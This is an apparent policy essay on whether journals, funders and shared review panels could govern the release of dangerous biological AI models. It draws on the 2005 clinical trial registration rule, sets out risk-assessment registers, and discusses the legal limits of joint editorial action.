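Suppose a leading journal announces that it will consider papers on protein-design models only if the authors keep the weights private until it has made a decision. For the university laboratory that developed Hasp, the fictional protein-design model, an article there is worth 10 points, an article in the next best journal 7, and a preprint alone 2.

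If the laboratory waits to release the weights, it has a 50% chance of getting into the leading journal and will otherwise publish in the next one, for an average of 8.5 points. It loses 2 points in users and citations by waiting, which leaves 6.5. If it releases the weights immediately, it can't submit to the leading journal, but the next one will still take the paper.

| Who requires authors to wait | Value of releasing immediately | Value of waiting |
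|---|---|---|
| Only the leading journal | 7 | 6.5 |
| Every suitable journal | 2 | 6.5 |

With these invented numbers, the laboratory ignores the leading journal's rule when no other journal has one, but waits if every suitable journal has the same rule, although the articles are worth no more than before. A single journal's influence depends on how much better it is than the next-best journal, and that difference may be small.

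The rule would also have to be public before the laboratory released anything. If an editor first asks about the weights when the manuscript arrives, the weights may already be online with the preprint. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for academic authors who have not yet released the weights and know that the journal would reject their article if they did, but it is false for a model like Evo 2, which was downloaded tens of thousands of times before the journal's decision.

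Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, sells access to a similar model. Its customers are drug companies, which can try the model before paying. A journal article might bring in a few more customers, but a year's delay would cost far more in lost sales, and a detailed methods section could help competitors. Larkspur therefore launches the model with a blog post and doesn't submit a paper.

Larkspur also has a good commercial reason to keep its weights private, since it would have less to sell if everyone had them. The more immediate danger is that it sells access to a customer who will misuse the model, and an editor wouldn't have seen the customer list even if Larkspur had submitted a paper. A company that gives its weights away to attract users, as DeepSeek did with R1, is a harder case because an editor has little to offer it in return for keeping them private.

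Larkspur's scientists may still want to publish. Several researchers on the R1 paper had left DeepSeek by the time it appeared, and some gave new addresses at Chinese universities, where an article in Nature is likely to help a career. A company that never lets its staff publish may struggle to recruit people who hope to return to academic research. Publication can also be advertising. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announced the article in Science and a free preview of the company's service in the same short update.

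If Larkspur submits a paper to please its scientists, the editor can probably get concessions that are easy for the company to make, such as a hazard statement, the results of misuse tests and an account of how it checks customers. If the editor asks it to suspend sales while a committee considers the risks, Larkspur can withdraw the paper and keep selling.

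## The 2005 clinical trial registration rule as a precedent

In 2005, a small group of medical journals got drug companies to register clinical trials long before they had a paper to submit. The journals announced they would no longer consider a trial unless the researchers had entered it in a public registry before the first patient joined. Few other journal policies have changed so much of what researchers do outside publishing, so the rule is an obvious model for anyone who wants journals to influence the release of AI models. However, a company that doesn't need a journal article can ignore an editor who asks it to delay a release, which drug companies could not do as easily.

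### Drug trials that nobody heard about

If a company runs six trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. *Our Censored Journals* describes Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, regarded the trial as a failure but considered publishing the favourable parts. New York State later sued the company's successor, GlaxoSmithKline, for fraud over this and related studies, and GlaxoSmithKline settled.

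The US Congress had already passed a law on trial registration in 1997, and the National Library of Medicine opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. But the law covered only trials testing whether a treatment worked for a serious or life-threatening condition, and only if the sponsor had applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an experimental drug. Most other registration was voluntary.

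### What the editors announced

On 8 September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) published an editorial, *Clinical Trial Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen et al., 2004), in all eleven of its member journals, including the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA and The Lancet. The editorial said that the journals would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the time enrolment began. The rule applied to trials that compared the effects of medical treatments on health, but not to early studies of toxicity or of how the body processes a drug.

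The editors accepted any registry that was free to the public, open to all registrants, searchable, run by a non-profit body and able to check its entries. They knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov. Each entry had to include the treatment, the hypothesis, the number of patients sought, the funder and the outcomes the researchers planned to measure. Because the planned outcomes were public, a company could not quietly replace its main outcome with a more favorable one.

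Many trials were already under way, and the editorial gave their researchers until 13 September 2005 to register them. The ICMJE later conceded in *Clinical Trials Registration* that its statement had not been "entirely clear", and it accepted older trials after the deadline if the researchers registered them before submitting a paper.

Some companies were entering phrases such as "investigational drug" in the registry's field for the drug's name. The editors responded in *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) by adopting a list of 20 required items from the World Health Organization. They said they would read the entries themselves and treat blank or uninformative answers as a failure to register.

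### Nearly 10,000 new entries in five months

In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005), Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked at the library that ran the registry, counted its records before and after the September deadline. The total rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, four weeks after the deadline. Most of the new entries arrived in the weeks around the deadline.

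The number of registered trials of treatments rose from 2,064 to 4,734 for companies and from 273 to 4,825 for universities, foundations and similar bodies. By October, all 20 of the largest drug companies by US sales had registered trials.

The entries also became more informative, though unevenly. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 entries for drug and vaccine trials left out the drug's name, but by October only one of 184 did. Companies still left the main outcome blank in 24% of the trials they added over the summer. Zarin and colleagues also read 657 of the completed outcome fields, all from the ten largest companies, and found that only 31% gave both a specific measurement and when researchers would take it. Some contained little more than "clinical response".

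### How much of this the journals caused

Zarin and colleagues did not compare the increase with trials the rule didn't cover, so their count alone can't show what caused it. At the time, newspapers were covering hidden drug data, and Congress was considering a stronger law. The drug industry was also about to open its own trials database, according to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004).

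Still, the details suggest that the journals caused most of the increase. Registrations peaked at the editors' deadline, and no new US law took effect that summer. Many of the new entries were for trials that the 1997 law didn't cover. Among the company trials added between May and October, 45% were outside the FDA's process for experimental drugs, compared with 4% of the company trials already registered in May. Most of the universities and foundations that had registered trials by October were outside the United States.

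Registration stayed above its earlier rate after the initial rush to register old trials. *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reports that the registry held 36,249 trials by May 2007. That works out to about 700 new trials a month after October 2005, compared with an average of about 200 a month in the registry's first five years.

Later in 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires researchers to register trials of many drugs and devices within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. After that, the journals' effect is much harder to separate from the law's. The act probably helped. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (Gopal, Wallach and colleagues, 2018) found that, among trials published from 2010 to 2015, late registration was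 less common for those with American sites and for those testing FDA-regulated treatments. But companies also registered on time more often than other sponsors, perhaps because they had more staff to do the paperwork.

The two rules set slightly different deadlines, so an American researcher who registers a trial two weeks after it starts has obeyed the law but broken the journals' rule.

### Late entries and lenient editors

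By 2017, registration at some point had become normal for trials in the better-studied journals. *Prevalence of trial registration varies by study characteristics and risk of bias* found that 95% of 370 trials published in 28 medical journals in the first half of that year had been registered before enrolment finished.

Compliance looks much worse if it means registering a trial before the first patient joined, as the journals require. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, found that only 33 of 108 trials published in the BMC series of journals in 2013 had done so. Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials*, found a rate of 42% among randomised trials published worldwide in 2018, even after excluding unregistered trials. More recent, narrower studies covering trials up to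 2022 found 59% in rheumatology and 69% in Switzerland.

Gopal and colleagues examined 486 trials in ten leading journals of American medical societies, all of which endorsed registration. Even with a 30-day grace period, only 340 of the trials (70%) were registered in time. Of the rest, 47 were not registered at all, so the journals were still publishing some trials that the rule should have kept out. These unregistered trials reported favourable results 89% of the time, compared with 64% for registered ones.

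The committee's own member journals also had problems with registration. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* covers trials published in ICMJE journals in the first two and a half years of the policy. In 17% of them, researchers substantially changed the main outcome in the registry between registering the trial and publishing it.

The newest evidence concerns papers that an editor had caught. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials that reached The BMJ between 2019 and 2021 without proper registration. Most were in a registry but had arrived late, typically by more than six months. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176, or 88%, and 96 of those papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the published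 papers openly admitted the problem. (The BMJ itself published one, after its authors explained that a mistyped email address had delayed their registration by a few days.)

These trials are a selected group, so the figures don't measure compliance in general. They show how easily authors can take a paper that breaks a well-known rule to another journal, even when editors can detect the breach by comparing two dates. The trials appeared a median of 12 months after submission to The BMJ, so its refusals did no more than delay most of them.

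The ICMJE can't do much about lenient journals. More than 2,900 journals once said they supported its guidelines, but it had no way to check their compliance. In April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of these journals because many did not follow the recommendations. Some publishers openly set a weaker rule. BPG's *Clinical trial registration* (2016), last updated in March 2026, gives authors six months after the first patient enrols to register a trial.

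### Would the same conditions hold for AI models?

Eleven journals were few enough to agree on one text and publish it on the same day, and important enough that researchers worldwide changed their plans. Prestige is similarly concentrated in biological AI, where Nature and Science between them published AlphaFold 3, AlphaGenome, Evo 2 and ESM3. A handful of editors could therefore reach many of the best-known models, but they would miss those presented at computer science conferences or not published at all.

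ClinicalTrials.gov had been running for more than four years when the editors announced their rule. The government paid for it, it accepted trials from any country, and its staff checked entries for gaps and inconsistencies. If the editors had needed to build a registry first, they probably couldn't have enforced a deadline ten months away. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent place to register the risks of a biological AI model. RAND's planned observatory is meant to estimate those risks, which is different from keeping dated records that an editor can look up.

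Any editor could apply the trial rule without knowing much about the disease, because it required only a registration number and two dates. Editors still often made mistakes. When Blanco and colleagues rechecked 287 trials that BMJ editors had flagged as improperly registered, they could confirm only 239. A rule against publishing dangerous models would require a judgement on which specialists disagree, as they did for nearly two years over Microsoft's DNA screening paper, so an editor who wanted to be lenient could probably find an expert to support the decision.

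Drug companies also needed the journals. A good result in the New England Journal of Medicine can persuade doctors to prescribe a drug, and the people who write treatment guidelines rely on published trials. The academic doctors who ran the trials needed articles for their careers. University developers of AI models have the same need, but a company like the fictional Larkspur can show customers what its model does without publishing an article. The trial rule would have been much weaker if drug companies could have demonstrated their products to patients as easily.

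### Asking for disclosure and asking for restraint

A deeper problem with the analogy is that registration fits journals' purpose of publishing research. It makes researchers reveal trials they might prefer to hide, which benefits editors, readers and rival scientists. A journal that refuses a paper on a dangerous model, or asks for the model's weights to stay private, is working against its own interest in publishing important results and against its rules on sharing code.

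Another difference is that partial compliance produces most of the benefit of a disclosure rule but may produce very little of the benefit of a restriction. If researchers run 20 trials of a drug and register 18, a doctor who searches the registry will get a slightly distorted picture, but a far better one than without a registry. If 20 research groups develop models that could each help someone start a pandemic, and 18 keep the weights private, an attacker needs only one of the other two. Keeping the 18 private may then prevent little harm, particularly if the two public models can do much the same.

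Late compliance is also more useful for trial registration than for withholding model weights. If a researcher registers a trial six months late, other people still learn that it exists, although the researcher loses some credibility because early results might have influenced the choice of outcome. Withholding weights six months after posting them protects almost nobody.

Finally, outsiders can audit disclosure. Gopal and colleagues found the unregistered trials by searching public registries and writing to authors. Nobody could check in the same way whether a developer had privately shared a model it had promised to keep to itself.

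The success of the 2005 rule is therefore weak evidence that journals could keep dangerous models out of circulation, but better evidence that they could get developers to record something publicly, or at least with a trusted third party, before releasing a model.

### Registering a risk assessment

The closest workable copy of the trial rule would be for journals to consider a paper on a biological AI model only if its developers had registered a risk assessment beforehand. The editor would ask for a registration number and dates instead of judging from scratch how dangerous the model is. Unlike the hazard statement described earlier, the developers' assessment would be written before they knew the results and before anyone could download the model.

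A developer would register twice. The university laboratory behind Hasp, the fictional protein-design model, might make these entries:

| | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Possible misuse | "Someone could use Hasp to help a virus attach to human cells." | Any new misuse the laboratory has noticed |
| Training data | The planned datasets, and the viral proteins it will leave out | The data it actually used |
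| Tests | The stand-in tasks, the open tools for comparison and a plan to fine-tune the model | Every result, including the worrying ones |
| Limit | "If Hasp clearly beats both open tools after fine-tuning, we will keep the weights private." | Whether Hasp passed the limit |
| Release | The provisional plan | What the laboratory will release, to whom and when |

The row for the limit serves the same purpose as the main outcome of a trial. A laboratory that sees its results before deciding what counts as dangerous will be tempted to set the limit just above them. If it has named the limit in advance, an editor can check whether the limit later changed. The registry would have to keep old versions of each entry, since researchers could detect changed trial outcomes only by comparing versions.

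A model's release date is easier to check than the date its training started, because hosting sites and preprint servers show when files were posted, while only the developers may know when training began. Trial researchers have sometimes changed a start date in the registry to make a late registration look on time. AI developers could do the same with less risk of discovery, since no patients or hospitals could contradict them. Journals could therefore require registration before release and encourage it before training, when leaving out dangerous data is easiest.

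A journal would have to word its question carefully. The BMJ asked authors whether their trial was prospectively registered, and 60 of 72 whose trials were registered late answered yes. Blanco and colleagues think some authors confused registration with ethical approval or didn't know what prospective registration meant, and others may have feared rejection. They recommend asking for exact dates, the registration number and a link. A journal asking about an AI model would also have to define "release", including whether it covers weights sent to a collaborator or a free website with no download.

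Much of each registry entry would have to stay confidential. In their 2004 editorial, the editors expected companies to object that public registration would reveal their plans to competitors, and argued that greater public trust would make up for this disadvantage. That argument doesn't work for a list of a model's most dangerous abilities. The registry could publish only the developer's name, a number and a date, and show the rest to editors and their chosen assessors. It would then need better security than ClinicalTrials.gov, and outsiders could audit the dates but not the contents.

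The short, nested questions suggested earlier would keep the burden down. A group whose model counts cells could register in a few minutes. Developers who fine-tuned an existing model could refer to the original model's assessment and describe only the new data. Models trained before the rule began would need a transition like the one for older trials, which would let developers register them up to the day of submission.

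### What registration would leave unsolved

Such a register would make it harder to report misuse tests selectively. If a laboratory listed five tests and its paper gave three results, the editor could ask about the other two. Registration would also make developers who had never considered misuse do so while they could still change the training data or the release plan. And it would let journals influence developers in the months before submission. Under such a rule, Evo 2's developers would have needed an entry by February 2025, when they released the model, for Nature to consider their paper later.

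A similar rule for AI models would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous one. A developer could register an alarming assessment, post the weights the next day and still satisfy the rule. Journals could also require independent approval of the assessment, but they would then be relying on expert judgement again rather than just checking dates.

An honest assessment can also be wrong. The original Evo's developers could easily have registered a respectable assessment, and other scientists would still have undone the model's safeguard within weeks. The proposed fine-tuning test might have revealed this weakness, but only if the developers had thought to include it.

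Companies that don't want to publish articles would ignore the register, and some academics would fill it with phrases as empty as "investigational drug". Others would take an unregistered paper to a more lenient journal, as researchers did with the BMJ trials. Such evasion would weaken a register less than it weakens an outright refusal to publish, because each missing entry deprives the public of only one assessment.

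Editors might also be reluctant to enforce the rule. Rejecting a paper on a good vaccine-design model because a student registered it a week late would seem petty, and similar sympathy may explain why journals accept so many late trials. Editors could publish such papers with a prominent note about the missing assessment and reject only those on models with a worrying ability. But if they seldom reject papers, the threat of rejection will not make many authors register on time.

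Publishers could test the idea with fairly little effort. A few journals could announce a starting date and count the registered assessments before and after it, as Zarin and colleagues did with trials. If half of the journals started a year later, comparing the two groups would also help separate the rule's effect from that of any new law, which was possible only indirectly with the 2005 figures. The journals should also count how many developers changed their data or release plans after registering, because even thousands of registrations would add little safety if every model were released exactly as planned.

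## What authority and coordination journals would need

Eleven medical journals launched the trial registration rule by publishing the same editorial, and each editor then mostly had to check registration dates. A joint policy on dangerous AI models would be harder to run, because someone would have to decide which models are dangerous and editors would have to accept that decision even when they would rather publish.

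### Four sources of authority

A journal chooses what it prints, so it can refuse a paper. If editors agree on a policy, other journals can refuse the paper too. Funders and institutions can lend some of their authority, for example by requiring researchers to follow an outside panel's decision. A law can bind people who have no dealings with journals or funders.

| Source of authority | What it can compel | Whom it leaves out |
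|---|---|---|
| A journal's right to choose | Authors who want to appear in that journal must answer its questions and meet its conditions | Authors who will publish elsewhere, and developers with no paper |
| Agreement among editors | The same, at every journal that joins and keeps its word | Journals that stay out, and developers with no paper |
| Delegation by funders or institutions | Grant holders and staff must comply or risk their money or jobs | Companies and privately funded groups |
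| Law | Everyone in the country must comply or face penalties | Developers and publishers abroad |

Only the last two still apply after authors withdraw a paper. If a grant required researchers to keep a model's weights private until a panel had reviewed the model, that requirement would apply whichever journal they chose. But US government review of risky biology covers only federally funded research, according to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Act, would also address research without federal funding.

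### What editors agreed in 2003

Editors have tried to agree on security before. In February 2003, less than two years after someone mailed anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists, 32 journal editors released a joint statement at a scientific meeting in Denver. According to The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, they urged other editors to design ways of reviewing sensitive papers and to remove dangerous information. They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for others to verify the work, which is sometimes the same detail that makes a paper dangerous.

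The statement acknowledged that editors might occasionally find a paper's potential harm greater than its benefit, and said they should then have it changed or reject it. But it set no threshold and created no shared committee or penalty for journals that ignored it. Editors promised only to consider the problem and act on their own judgement.

The 2003 guidelines seem to have influenced procedures more than decisions. Editors can sincerely agree that some papers are too dangerous to publish, yet hardly ever judge a particular paper to be so. They later reviewed the 1918 influenza, H5N1 and horsepox papers for security risks and published them all. Ron Atlas, who had urged other editors to adopt the guidelines while president of the American Society for Microbiology, later sat on the PLOS ONE committee that unanimously approved the horsepox paper.

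### Who could bring the journals together?

Four existing bodies could organise something stronger.

ICMJE, which created the trial registration rule, is small enough to agree quickly, but its members edit general medical journals, and most papers on biological AI models are published elsewhere. It also hasn't made dual-use research a priority. ICMJE (2026) lists the January changes to its recommendations, which include a new section on AI in publishing and revised guidance on misconduct and trial registration. Neither that list nor the section headings of the recommendations mention dual-use research.

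The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers in every field on problems such as plagiarism and disputed authorship. Its members include far more of the journals that matter for biological AI than those of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The World Association of Medical Editors reaches many small medical journals around the world that have no seat on ICMJE. Both COPE and the World Association could spread a policy widely, but neither has biosecurity experts on staff to apply it.

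STM, the International Association of Scientific, Technical, and Medical Publishers, is the trade association of the large publishers. Publishers that join must confirm that they follow STM's ethical principles or equivalent ones, such as COPE's. A dual-use rule in those principles would reach thousands of journals at once. But STM is a defendant in a lawsuit over its existing principles.

None of these bodies seems to have produced a common method for judging dual-use papers. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) states that there is no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits. Many editors and publishers assess manuscripts voluntarily, but not consistently. In its 2022 guidance framework, WHO provides a checklist for publishers and editors and asks them to help reduce risks throughout a research project. These are moral duties, since WHO cannot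 penalise a publisher for ignoring them.

At a September 2025 meeting, WHO, publishers and editors discussed the problems caused by differing definitions of dual-use research. Two journals with different definitions can each follow their own rules faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the same paper. The participants wanted assessments to be more consistent, which would first require a shared definition.

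### What the National Academies workshop proposed

Participants in the April 2025 workshop described the current approach as ad hoc and suggested three improvements, according to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025). First, an authoritative working group would write an ethical framework for computational biology, drawing on those of other fields and starting with the most dangerous activities. Second, funders, institutions and journals would share clear thresholds for when to act. Third, an advisory group would give consistent answers about particular cases. One option for this group was a committee of US government agencies.

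But journals may not follow a government body's advice. Michael Imperiale told the workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not followed the US advisory board's first recommendation on the H5N1 papers. A new advisory group would have the same weakness unless journals agreed beforehand how to treat its advice. The participants did not settle whether the field needs a governing body or should rely on personal responsibility.

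In the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), Jaime Yassif of NTI argues that managed access will work only if it is aligned with journals' policies on sharing. Without that alignment, hardly any journal would take the paper on the restricted epidemic model. Journals could fix this without agreeing on anything else if each added a line to its code policy accepting managed access as a valid reason not to publish a high-risk model.

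### When a government can stop publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, but it doesn't require private journals to publish anything. Journals are therefore free to refuse papers that the government could not ban.

US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, an official order that stops someone from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did temporarily stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government gave up the case after a newspaper published similar information. Even a court order, like a journal's refusal, left other publishers able to print the material.

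A law against publishing dangerous biological models would face similar challenges. Courts have treated computer code as speech, but they don't seem to have settled whether model weights are speech too. The more extreme and specific the danger, the better the government's chances of defending the law.

Editors can reject advice from officials, but if officials threaten publishers that ignore a journals' panel, a court could treat the panel's decisions as government censorship.

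### How export rules treat published work

Governments also restrict exports of some technology that could help someone make weapons. US rules largely exempt information and software that anyone can obtain freely, and extend the exemption to manuscripts that authors send to foreign editors and reviewers for publication.

Under the exemption, AI developers who post their weights for everyone are generally outside the rules, while those who keep the weights private and share them with a few colleagues abroad might need a licence. In January 2025 the US government issued controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not on openly published weights, and in May it said it would not enforce the controls. An editor who asks authors to withhold weights for safety could therefore expose them to legal duties that they would have avoided by releasing the weights publicly.

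Other countries read their exemptions differently. In 2012 the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, who led one of the H5N1 studies, get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to Science. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that he needed one, but a higher court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding the issue.

The US exemption for manuscripts may not cover a confidential hazard statement, because the exemption depends on the authors' intention to publish, and they don't intend to publish the statement. A panel with members in several countries would need legal advice before sending such statements abroad.

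### Could a joint refusal break competition law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If publishers agree not to print certain papers, an author could claim that the agreement illegally shuts them out as a supplier.

Four researchers have already sued six of the largest publishers and STM over other common practices. In Uddin v. Elsevier, they argued that the publishers used STM's principles to agree not to pay peer reviewers, to make authors submit to one journal at a time, and to stop authors from sharing manuscripts under review. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2026) dismissed the case on 30 January. Judge Hector Gonzalez found that the principles did not bind STM's members, and he described the one on multiple submissions as "designed to guide, not govern". Since he found no agreement,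 he did not consider whether the practices were reasonable.

The researchers appealed. In June the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition, filed a brief supporting them. (Some of its board members or advisers, or their law firms, represent the researchers, but the institute says they had no part in the decision to file.) The institute emphasises that publishers must accept the principles, or equivalent ones, when they join STM, and that several publishers' websites forbid multiple submissions.

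The institute also cites Supreme Court cases in which a reassuring label didn't help the defendants. In 1975 the Court treated a schedule of lawyers' fees as price fixing because lawyers kept to it, even though its defenders called it "purely advisory". In 1978 the Court ruled against an engineering society whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society had argued that the ban protected the public from inferior work.

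On 11 September, Perlman (2026) reported in *Academic Publishers Tell 2nd Circ. Antitrust Case Fell Short* that the publishers had asked the appeals court to reject the researchers' case. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

A panel on dangerous models would be easier to defend than either of the older schemes, because it would not affect prices and would deal with very few papers. But the engineers also said they were protecting the public, so publishers can't rely on good intentions alone. A court is less likely to see an agreement in loose guidance than in a binding rule, but journals are more likely to ignore guidance.

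### A minimal joint scheme

A scheme can avoid much of this legal risk by sharing expert advice and leaving every decision to the individual journal. It would need six parts:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger list | Editors refer a paper only if the model has a new, tested ability that could make a pandemic worse, or learned from sensitive data that outsiders can't get |
| Shared panel | Three members vote on whether to recommend ordinary publication, publication with conditions, or refusal |
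| Time limit | After six weeks without an answer, the journal proceeds as it would have without the panel |
| Appeal | Authors receive written reasons and can ask three different members to decide again within four weeks |
| Earlier preprints | If the weights are already public, the panel considers only what is still private |
| Public statistics | The panel reports each year how many papers it received, what it recommended, how long it took and how often journals followed its advice |

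The three members would come from a larger pool, so that each case has one member who knows machine learning, one who knows viruses and one who knows security. If editors referred 60 papers a year, twice the earlier estimate for all Red and Amber models released since September 2024, and each member spent eight hours on each paper, the panel would need 1,440 hours a year. At $150 an hour, that would cost $216,000 a year, or $36,000 each for six large publishers, not including appeals and administration.

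If the panel has not decided within the time limit, the paper can be published, because otherwise a slow or understaffed panel could block it by doing nothing. For a paper that clearly belongs in the most serious category, the authors and editor could agree to wait longer.

The rule on preprints prevents pointless refusals, but by itself it would reward authors who release their weights early to avoid the panel. Journals could reduce this incentive by letting developers consult the panel before posting anything. They could also combine the scheme with the register of risk assessments described earlier, which developers would have to use before release.

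The panel also needs to recognise a paper when a second journal receives it. STM's Duplicate Submission Checker already detects whether authors have sent an article to more than one journal, according to the American Antitrust Institute. A similar tool could show the second editor the panel's earlier recommendation. It should not blacklist the authors, since they may have fixed the problem and a shared blacklist would be much harder to defend in court.

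### A journal that publishes anyway

Suppose the panel recommends that the developers of Hasp, the fictional protein-design model, keep its weights private. The developers would rather release the weights, so they withdraw the paper and look for a journal outside the scheme.

If nine of the ten suitable journals follow the panel's advice but the tenth has a 50% chance of accepting the paper with the weights, the panel's recommendation fails half the time. With three such journals outside the scheme, each deciding independently, it fails about 88% of the time. Persuading the last few journals to join would therefore do more good than making the panel stricter.

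A member journal could also ignore the advice. The scheme has no fines, and this would come to light only afterwards, in the annual statistics. That much disclosure could be enough for journals in the assurance problem described earlier, which want to refuse dangerous papers as long as others do too, but not for a journal that cares mainly about prestige.

The best defence is to offer publication on conditions and seldom refuse outright, which a single editor can do alone. Most university researchers would probably accept managed access rather than settle for a less prestigious journal.

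### A publisher in another country

A publisher abroad may want to join but be unable to send sensitive manuscripts to a foreign panel because its government forbids it or requires a licence, as the Dutch government did. The publisher may also distrust a panel made up mostly of Americans. Workshop participants wanted international cooperation on controlled-access platforms so that the guidelines would not simply reflect US practice.

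Several regional panels could use the same trigger list. They would exchange their recommendations and general reasons but keep the manuscripts within their own regions. Authors might then favour the most lenient region, so the panels would have to compare past decisions regularly and discuss where they differ.

WHO could help keep the common list up to date. *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* describes WHO's standing group of experts as a source of independent advice on dual-use research and new technologies. The group advises WHO and does not handle manuscripts for journals, but governments may accept a list from it more readily than one from a publishers' association. In 2003 Atlas said of the editors' guidelines, "It can't be done by one country", and this applies even more to files that anyone can download.

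### A harmless paper that the panel restricts

Suppose 5 of the 60 papers that reach the panel each year are dangerous and 55 are harmless. Each member wrongly judges a harmless paper to be dangerous 10% of the time and recognises a dangerous one 80% of the time. If members err independently, a majority vote among three of them will restrict a harmless paper about 2.8% of the time. Over a year, they would restrict about 1.5 harmless papers and about 4.5 of the 5 dangerous ones.

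Suppose every author whose paper is restricted appeals, and the restriction stands only if three new members also vote for it. The panel then restricts a harmless paper only about once in 23 years, but the number of dangerous papers it restricts falls from 4.5 to 4 a year.

These figures are too optimistic, because the members' errors won't be fully independent. In the worst case, where they always make the same mistakes, the panel restricts 5.5 harmless papers a year and appeals reverse none of those decisions. The members who hear appeals should therefore reach their own conclusions before they see the first group's reasons.

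A mistaken restriction would do limited damage if it applied only to the weights and expired after a year unless the panel renewed it. Refusing a paper outright by mistake would harm its authors far more, so journals should require all three panel members to agree before doing so.

### Who would hold the panel to account?

Critics could fairly object that a few unelected specialists would decide, in private, what other scientists may use. Some of those specialists might compete with the authors for grants. The panel might also expand its remit. The RAND framework covers serious threats to public health, crops, animals, the environment and national security. A panel with a definition that broad could justify examining many papers unrelated to pandemics.

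Editors already have similar power and use it with little scrutiny. A shared panel that gives reasons, hears appeals and publishes its figures would be more accountable than a journal committee that does none of this.

But the objection becomes stronger as more journals follow the panel's advice, because authors couldn't avoid the panel by trying another journal. If no editor ever disagrees with the panel, its formally advisory status also makes no difference to authors.

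Publishers might appoint panel members who favor publication, and governments might appoint members who favor secrecy. Editors' associations, funders and scientific societies could instead each choose a third of the pool, for fixed terms. Every two years, outside reviewers could reread a sample of the papers the panel restricted and cleared, and publish the error rates. The scheme could end after five years unless the journals voted to renew it.

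Snyder and colleagues propose an independent authority that would give routine technical help, let scientists report incidents without punishment and gradually increase penalties for those who break the rules. Journals could themselves provide the technical help and a way to report incidents without punishment. Penalties that reach beyond publication would need a funder or a legislature, and scientists could also complain to that funder or legislature when the authority gets a decision wrong.

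Nobody has yet measured how accurately such a panel would judge AI models. Until someone does, giving the panel a binding veto would be hard to justify, but a trial in which it advises on conditions and journals publish the results would be fairly easy to justify.

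## Review by institutions and funders before publication

Even a well-run panel of journals would see a model only after its developers had built it. Premise 6 is that no earlier checkpoint works better. The main alternative is earlier review by a funder, an institution or the developer.

### The argument that publication is too late

Michael Imperiale, Richard Sever and Valda Vinson of Science all wanted review to begin before researchers submit a paper. According to the National Academies, Vinson told the April 2025 workshop that journals come last, and wanted someone to assess the risks and decide who gets access before then. Sever wanted funders and researchers to start the discussion while they can still adjust the research plan.

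He said nobody can close the door "after the horse has bolted", and wanted a system for identifying what to worry about earlier in the process. He still thought that journals can and should be gatekeepers. The two positions are compatible if an early review tells editors which papers need care.

Anthony Gitter went further and told the National Academies workshop that researchers might sometimes do better not to start a project. An editor can't offer that advice in time. By the time the paper on Hasp, the fictional protein-design model, reaches a journal, the laboratory has spent its grant and a student needs the article. A funder with the same worry could have asked for different training data before the laboratory spent any of the money.

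| Stage | Who can review | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before funding | The funder and its advisers | Whether the project happens, and its aims |
| Before training | A committee at the institution | The training data and the planned tests |
| After training | The same committee, with test results | The release of weights, code and data |
| At submission | The journal | The text, and any files that are still private |

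### US policy from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the United States issued a policy on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (United States Government, 2024). For research on the pathogens, it required a review by officials who did not report directly to the head of the funding agency. They could approve a project only if its benefits justified its risks and no safer method was equally effective. A journal editor can also ask about safer methods, but by then the researchers have already used the riskier one.

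The guidance on computational work was one paragraph long and voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it. The government encouraged institutions to oversee research, whoever funded it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. The institution would consider whether the research should go ahead and how to share the results.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a new policy and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, then ended support for such projects run by foreign groups in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the others, according to the University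 of Maine. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy.

The replacement from the United States Government (2026) is dated 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as spreading more easily or evading immunity, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can still get money after a review:

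1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition.
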